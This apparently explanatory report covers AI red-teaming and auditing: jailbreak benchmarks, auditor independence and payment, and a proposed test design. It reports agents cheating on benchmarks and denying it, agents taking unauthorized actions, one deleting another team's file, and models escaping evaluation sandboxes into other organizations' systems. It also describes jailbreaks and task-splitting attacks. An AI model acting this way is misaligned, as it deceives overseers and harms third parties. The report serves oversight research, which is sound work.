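In December 2026, Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how leading models do on its safety tests. It covers 17 benchmarks, has reports on 78 models, and combines adversarial and commissioned methods. Gray Swan's competitions supply many of the attacks. Its own researchers write the benchmarks and run each new model on them, which makes comparisons between models fairer than in a bounty. The firm keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them.

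Two of the benchmarks measure how often a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons, and a third measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The rates for two models released in November 2026 are:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

At a success rate of 1.4%, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent. In practice, a developer might block the account before then, or the attacker might learn from each failure and improve.

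*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the cheating benchmark tests each model in 25 scenarios across 11 environments. In one example, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The benchmark has too few tests to separate models with similar rates. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to that of either model in the table. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 62.8%, and xAI's Grok 4.7, at 50.9%, clearly cheated more often.

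Models can rank very differently on different benchmarks. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting hidden instructions but cheated more than OpenAI's. A buyer who looked at only one of these tests could easily pick the wrong model for the job.

Gray Swan's latest competition, held in November, drew 4,508 people, and 1,179 of them broke at least one model. Participants made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The overall rate was 3.4% in the 2025 competition, but the models, tasks and attackers had all changed, so the difference between the two rates doesn't show how much model safety changed.

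Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but also sells private tests to AI developers. It promises to release all results from the public tests. Its incentives are mixed, since a harsh report might annoy a customer but also shows other companies why they need testing. It is mildly reassuring that Gray Swan reported a 94.3% success rate for attackers who had 15 attempts against Nvidia's Nemotron model, even though it is working with Nvidia on 12 more benchmarks.

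### Other test reports from 2026

Developers release most major models with a system card, a report that describes the tests they ran. A score in a system card can be accurate and still mislead if nobody checked how the model got it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) notes that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported a near-perfect score on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, without an audit for cheating.

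Kouremetis works for the security company Dreadnode, which ran 22 models on 23 exercises and examined 1,518 records of what they did. In 37.1% of the passes, the model had cheated, for example by finding a published solution online. The average pass rate was 41.5%, or 26.1% if cheating counts as failing.

Earlier audits had found far less cheating. The American standards agency NIST found it in 0.3% of Cybench records, and another study found it in 3.4% of successful ones. Dreadnode sells security services and gains from alarming results, but its motive is probably not the main reason for the gap. The audits didn't all use the same denominator, and cheating depended heavily on the instructions. When Dreadnode listed the forbidden behavior and warned that cheating meant failure, the rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%.

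Government testers have reported similar problems. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) describes tests by the UK institute in which all five leading models cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most wouldn't admit it when asked. Stokel-Walker reported in August, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, that agents using the two companies' models had taken unauthorized actions online during a British evaluation. The British government funds the institute's work, so its staff's salaries don't depend on satisfying developers, but they may still need a developer's cooperation to see a model before its release.

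Evaluators outside government can depend financially on developers without charging them for work. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that the nonprofit evaluator got 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as donations from their personal wealth. Transluce received no money from the companies themselves and had done no paid evaluations. It refuses money that would give a funder control over what it publishes.

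Those rules protect finished reports but do less to counter the hope of future favors. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the evaluators' own independence standard, which Transluce follows, can't stop a developer from using future access to influence a current evaluation, and that its employment check misses pending job offers. Gujarat's auditors likewise depended on the factories to rehire them.

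### The comparison nobody has published

These exercises show that paid outsiders can find failures that a developer's own tests missed, and some measure how often. They give little evidence that the outsiders' motive was the reason. As with software bounties, the outsiders usually had more people and more hours than a hired team, and usually tested the system second.

Anthropic used both kinds of reviewer, but on different prototypes of its classifiers, so their results aren't directly comparable. HackerOne's bounty hunters attacked one prototype, while Gray Swan, the UK institute and another testing company, Haize Labs, attacked others. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper on the next generation of the defense, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank HackerOne for supporting the human red teaming, and the British and American institutes and the research group FAR.AI for testing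 "various versions" of the system.

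## How should AI red teams be structured?

Nobody has fairly compared testers paid per flaw with testers paid by the day on the same AI model, so anyone planning a red team has to rely on evidence from factories, software companies and courts. That evidence supports some design choices well and others hardly at all.

The most detailed proposal is *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage wrote with several dozen coauthors. It grades audits by how much confidence they justify. A first-level audit examines one system for a few weeks, relies heavily on what the company says, and might cost $300,000 to $600,000. A second-level audit takes months, includes internal documents and interviews with staff, and might cost $1 million or more. At the two highest levels, auditors would monitor a company continuously and try to catch deliberate deception, but these levels aren't practical yet. The paper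 recommends the first level for all developers within about a year of the state of the art, and says the most advanced ones should reach the second level soon. Many of the coauthors work for organizations that evaluate AI models, so they could gain from more auditing.

### Who chooses and pays

The Gujarat trial is the best evidence against letting a company hire its own auditor, although it tested new rules on selection, payment and checking together. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared audit systems in finance, health and environmental regulation. It concluded that audits alone are unlikely to hold AI developers accountable, and that the results depend on how the surrounding institutions work. It favored a board to oversee and accredit auditors, and a national incident reporting system to help auditors decide where to look.

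*Frontier AI Auditing* lists several other possible payers but doesn't choose between them, because so few studies have tested them. Each has its own interests:

| Payer | Main attraction | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Quick to arrange | The auditor may want to be rehired |
| Industry levy or regulator's fund | No single developer can withhold the fee | Whoever runs the fund may have its own reasons to be lenient or harsh |
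| Insurer | Loses money if it underestimates a risk | Cares mostly about losses it has insured |
| Business customers | Want a product that works safely | Have less reason to care about harm to other people |

The levy seems the most promising, because the auditor's fee wouldn't depend on the developer's approval and the developer's customers or insurers wouldn't need to care about everyone else. But an outside body should also choose the auditor, as in Gujarat, or developers could still pick a lenient firm.

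Independence is harder to achieve with so few clients. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. A firm that split its work equally among six AI companies would get about 17% of its fees from each.

There are also few auditors to choose from. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety evaluations of the most advanced models. Many know people at the companies they assess. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, partly because the evaluator METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that has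 long warned about dangerous AI. Changing who pays won't remove either kind of tie. Recruiting academics and security testers would help more, because it would give whoever chooses the auditors more candidates.

### A flat fee or a reward for each flaw

Google's experience shows that higher rewards can lead testers to report more flaws. But a reward for finding flaws gives testers no reason to examine something that probably works, or to report that it does.

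*Frontier AI Auditing* says an auditor's payment shouldn't depend on the audit's results. That rule mainly guards against auditors who please the client, but it applies equally to a tester who earns more when the model looks worse. Someone paid per flaw can reliably show that a particular attack works, because others can repeat it, but they shouldn't judge whether the model is safe enough to release.

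This suggests paying a flat fee for systematic coverage and rewards for open-ended search. A small bonus for accuracy, as in Gujarat, could give the flat-fee team a reason to work carefully without making it prefer a particular result. The evidence for such a bonus is reasonably good where someone can repeat the auditor's measurements, but the bonus is untested for AI models.

### How much access to give

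*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access, where auditors can't see inside the model, as the minimum for an informative audit, because it lets them observe how the actual system behaves and carries fewer risks than deeper access.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue for much more access. An auditor who has the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, can mount stronger attacks, study the model's internal workings and retrain it to see what it could be made to do. They also want auditors to see training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results. The two papers agree that black-box testing is necessary but differ in emphasis over how often it is enough.

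The access a red team needs depends on the type of flaw it is looking for. Anthropic's auditing game suggests that inside access helps auditors find hidden aims. Ordinary access is often enough to find jailbreaks, since ordinary users will be the ones trying them. But testers should also get a version of the model without its safeguards, to learn how much harm it could do if the safeguards failed.

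Developers have promised deep access more readily than they have provided it. In September 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access," and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. They are to examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring.

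NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, but praised the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had acted voluntarily. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questioned whether Anthropic's approach would produce meaningful oversight, and Gyges objected that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time.

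A contract could fix the terms of access until the audit ends, so that auditors don't lose access after an awkward early finding. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that if a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do. New Jersey's special master could have drawn one when Draeger withheld its breathalyzer code, but found the machine reliable anyway.

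### Looking beyond the model

The breathalyzer cases strongly support a broad scope. Wrong settings and bad calibration affected far more tests than any confirmed bug in the code, and AI systems have settings that change much more often. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes four ways in which an audit can be right about what it examined and still mislead:

- The auditors test the company's flagship product, while a riskier internal model has fewer safeguards.
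- The developer changes a filter, a tool or the instructions given to the model after the test.
- Parts that are safe separately become dangerous together. A model that refuses a harmful request in one conversation may help with it when someone splits the task into harmless-looking steps.
- The public product is secure, but a thief can copy the weights from a poorly protected server and use them without any safeguards.

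Test environments are also a risk. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and got into other organizations' systems without authorization. A team that examined only the finished model's answers could easily miss the weak barrier that allowed this.

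Auditors should read incident records, check which safeguards are switched on and interview the people who respond to alerts. Access to records can matter more than a reviewer's motive. In the Horizon case, even the Post Office's own expert accepted that the system had at least a dozen bugs after he saw Fujitsu's error logs.

Some tests work better without special access. If a developer gives its testers marked accounts and exempts them from its usual limits, it can't learn whether its monitoring would have caught them. A few testers should use ordinary accounts, and the staff who watch for abuse shouldn't know which accounts are theirs.

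### Judging severity and discouraging false alarms

As in software bug bounties, developers have a reason to rate flaws as minor, and testers to rate them as severe. The obvious solution is an independent adjudicator. Gray Swan's competitions, where government experts could hear appeals, show that this is workable, but there is little direct evidence that adjudication improves accuracy.

The adjudicator should publish the criteria for severity before testing starts. Otherwise, each side can argue for whatever definition suits it once the results are in. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes letting the company correct factual errors and add missing context at set points, with its objections kept in the record and remaining disputes sent to arbitration. This seems right, because in Massachusetts two alarming findings about a breathalyzer turned out to be harmless once the maker's programmer explained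 them.

False reports should carry some penalty, now that AI can write them almost for free. Suppose the smallest reward is $5,000 and each report requires a $1,000 deposit, which the tester loses if the adjudicator rejects the report. Testers would then expect to profit only from reports with more than about a 17% chance of being accepted (1,000 ÷ 6,000). If checking a report takes five hours at $200 an hour, the deposit also covers the cost of checking a false one.

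But a talented student may not have $1,000 to risk. The adjudicator could waive the deposit for testers with a good record and let newcomers have one report open at a time without a deposit. Testers should also get their money back if the flaw was real but less severe than they thought. The case for deposits rests mostly on the incentive model, since the experiences of curl and Google show only that the problem is real.

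### Publication and safe harbor

A safe harbor is a promise not to sue or ban good-faith testers. Without one, someone who tries to jailbreak a model may break its terms of use and lose their account, even if they report the flaw responsibly. Draeger's cease-and-desist letter to two reviewers in Washington shows that reviewers do face legal threats. No one knows how many flaws go unreported because of such threats.

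*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes three changes borrowed from software security. Testers would report flaws on a standard form and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would accept reports about a broad range of flaws and offer testers legal protection. A coordinating body would pass reports on to everyone they affect. This coordination matters especially for AI because jailbreaks often work on several companies' models.

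*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends safe harbors that protect testers from lawsuits and account bans, but only if they disclose flaws responsibly and don't misuse what they find. Paid auditors may need protection too, since a small firm could reasonably fear a lawsuit if its honest report caused a developer's share price to fall. However, careless auditors should still be liable, or victims of a disaster might be unable to recover damages from anyone. Developers can promise most of these protections in their terms of use today, without waiting for a law.

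The right to publish is harder to settle, because full publication might spread instructions for making weapons, but a developer with a veto can hide bad results. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that the board and senior executives get the full report, while the public gets a summary that the auditor certifies as fair. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a developer generally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days when a qualifying evaluator has tested a model already on the market.

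Publishing a certified summary by a fixed date, with the dangerous details removed, would be better than relying on certification or a deadline alone. Deloitte's findings about Horizon could have become public years earlier if its contract with the Post Office had set a publication date.

### Checking the checkers

A second team can repeat part of an audit without knowing what the first team concluded. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that an oversight body inspect auditors this way, and that it measure how often different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. The second team may still miss the same flaws as the first, as can happen with other software. Both teams must test the same version of the model.

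Even a correct audit goes out of date. A new tool or a looser filter can change what a model does within days, so each conclusion should name the version and settings it covers and expire when they change significantly. There is no agreement on how big a change should count. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are also evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

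### The developers' case for hiring their own testers

Developers have good reason to be careful about whom they give access, because the safeguards on a model's public version no longer matter if someone steals its weights. Suppose each person with access has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights, whether through malice or a hacked laptop. The chance of a leak is then 0.8% with eight auditors and 18% with 200 bounty hunters. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that auditors use monitored devices or work on the company's premises. Some systems let each side keep its secrets during a test, but developers and evaluators have tried them only on small models.

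Some test materials are themselves dangerous. A set of questions about making a pathogen, with correct answers, would be useful to a terrorist, so a developer can't post it publicly for anyone who wants to help with testing.

A hired team can also work with the developer's engineers to learn why a safeguard works as it does, and to quickly rule out mistaken suspicions and test fixes. Besides finding faults, it can provide assurance by reporting what it examined, for how long and what it found. A hospital choosing a model needs that information at least as much as it needs a list of jailbreaks.

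These arguments strongly support vetting, secure rooms and flat fees, but they give little reason to let the developer pick the auditor or control the report, because a team that someone else chose can work in the same secure room. Engineers might cooperate a little less if they saw the auditors as intruders. But penetration testers already attack systems and then help to fix them, so an adversarial approach doesn't have to ruin the relationship.

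### What current rules require

None of the three main sets of rules for the most advanced models takes the choice of auditor away from the developer.

| Rules | Is an outside review required? | Who chooses and pays? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Generally yes, for companies that sign, if they can find qualified evaluators | The developer |
| California's SB 53 | No, but large developers must disclose how they use outside evaluators | The developer, if it hires any |
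| White House accord | Yes, though the pledge is voluntary | The developer |

The EU code is stronger than its voluntary status suggests because, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, developers who sign and follow it are presumed to comply with the EU's binding AI Act. But the code's exception for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator could be important while evaluators are scarce. Meta and the Chinese developers hadn't signed as of January 2026.

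SB 53 relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report how much outside evaluators helped assess a new model. A company that used none can comply by saying so. Customers might react badly to that, but the law doesn't require anyone to look for flaws.

Six companies joined the White House accord on September 29, 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which includes xAI. It calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a committee of independent board members. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

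On December 3 the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by December 31, according to the White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work before there is a standard to audit against, or end up advising on the standard they will later apply. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date has been set for the auditors to finish.

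The accord's wording also allows an easy audit. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, so a developer with modest aims for its system could pass. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. This is a fair question, even though Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits.

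OpenAI says its four embedded assessors fulfill its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, which shows that the accord requires much less than Altman promised.

Stronger arrangements are under discussion. Trump said in September that he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed the idea, modeled on the body that regulates American stockbrokers. An industry body might be too lenient with the industry as a whole, but no single company could fire it for an unfavorable report.

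### A million-dollar test

Suppose a developer pays $1 million in advance to test a new model, into an account it doesn't control, so it can't end the test early if the results are bad. An outside standards body appoints an adjudicator, who picks the commissioned team from a list of qualified firms. Everyone tests the same frozen version of the model over the same ten weeks, so neither team has the advantage of going second.

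| Part | Budget | How it is spent | What it should catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned team with full access | $500,000 | 2,250 hours at $200, plus up to $50,000 for accuracy | Hidden aims, weak monitoring, unsafe settings, and safety policies that staff don't follow |
| Rewarded outside team | $300,000 | $275,000 in rewards and $25,000 for accounts and computing | Jailbreaks and other failures that a user or criminal could cause |
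| Adjudicator | $200,000 | 500 hours judging reports, 450 hours of back-checks by a second team, and 50 hours writing up the results | False alarms, wrong severity ratings and careless auditing |

The commissioned budget pays for five or six people working full-time. They might spend 900 hours on the model, 900 on safeguards and monitoring, and 450 on incident records and interviews. Their fee is in the range for a first-level audit, so they can't examine the whole company despite their access.

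The outside team consists of vetted testers who use the model as customers do, without seeing its weights. They earn $20,000 for each consequential defect and $5,000 for each lesser one. The reward budget covers ten consequential defects and fifteen lesser ones. The developer should promise to add money if the testers find more, because testing should continue on a model with more flaws than expected. Any money left over can pay for a second round of testing after the developer has made its fixes.

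The adjudicator needs a rule for what counts as a flaw, because an attack on a model may work only sometimes. One option is to run each attack 100 times and call it consequential if it produces seriously dangerous help at least five times. An attack with a 10% success rate would meet this standard about 98% of the time. One with a 1% success rate would almost never meet it, but should still earn the smaller reward, because a patient attacker could use it. Two attacks count as one flaw if a single fix stops both.

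Unlike hunters in an ordinary bounty, the outside team must be paid in full for a flaw even if the commissioned team has also found it. Otherwise, testers would avoid the obvious places, and we could learn little from the overlap between the teams' findings. The teams also mustn't see each other's findings until the end.

Suppose the commissioned team finds eight consequential defects in the model's public behavior, and the outside team finds ten. The capture-recapture estimate of the total is 8 × 10 divided by the number they share:

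| Defects both teams found | Known defects | Estimated total | Estimated still hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| 4 | 14 | 20 | 6 |
| 1 | 17 | 80 | 63 |

If the two teams share seven defects, the search may be nearly complete, though both may just have tried the same well-known tricks. If they share four, several more defects would probably remain after the 14 known ones were fixed, so the developer should pay for another round before releasing the model. If they share only one, dozens may remain, or the teams may have searched in very different ways. The figure of 63 is too uncertain to publish as an estimate, but it is a good reason to bring in a third team before release.

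The back-checks cover problems that only the commissioned team could see, such as an alert that nobody answers, because the overlap reveals nothing about them. Suppose the commissioned team divides its work into ten equal areas, and a second team repeats two of them, chosen at random. If the first team was careless in five areas, there is a 78% chance that the second team will repeat at least one of those five. If it was careless in only one, the chance is 20%. Back-checks on this scale should discourage widespread carelessness, but they will probably miss carelessness in a single area.
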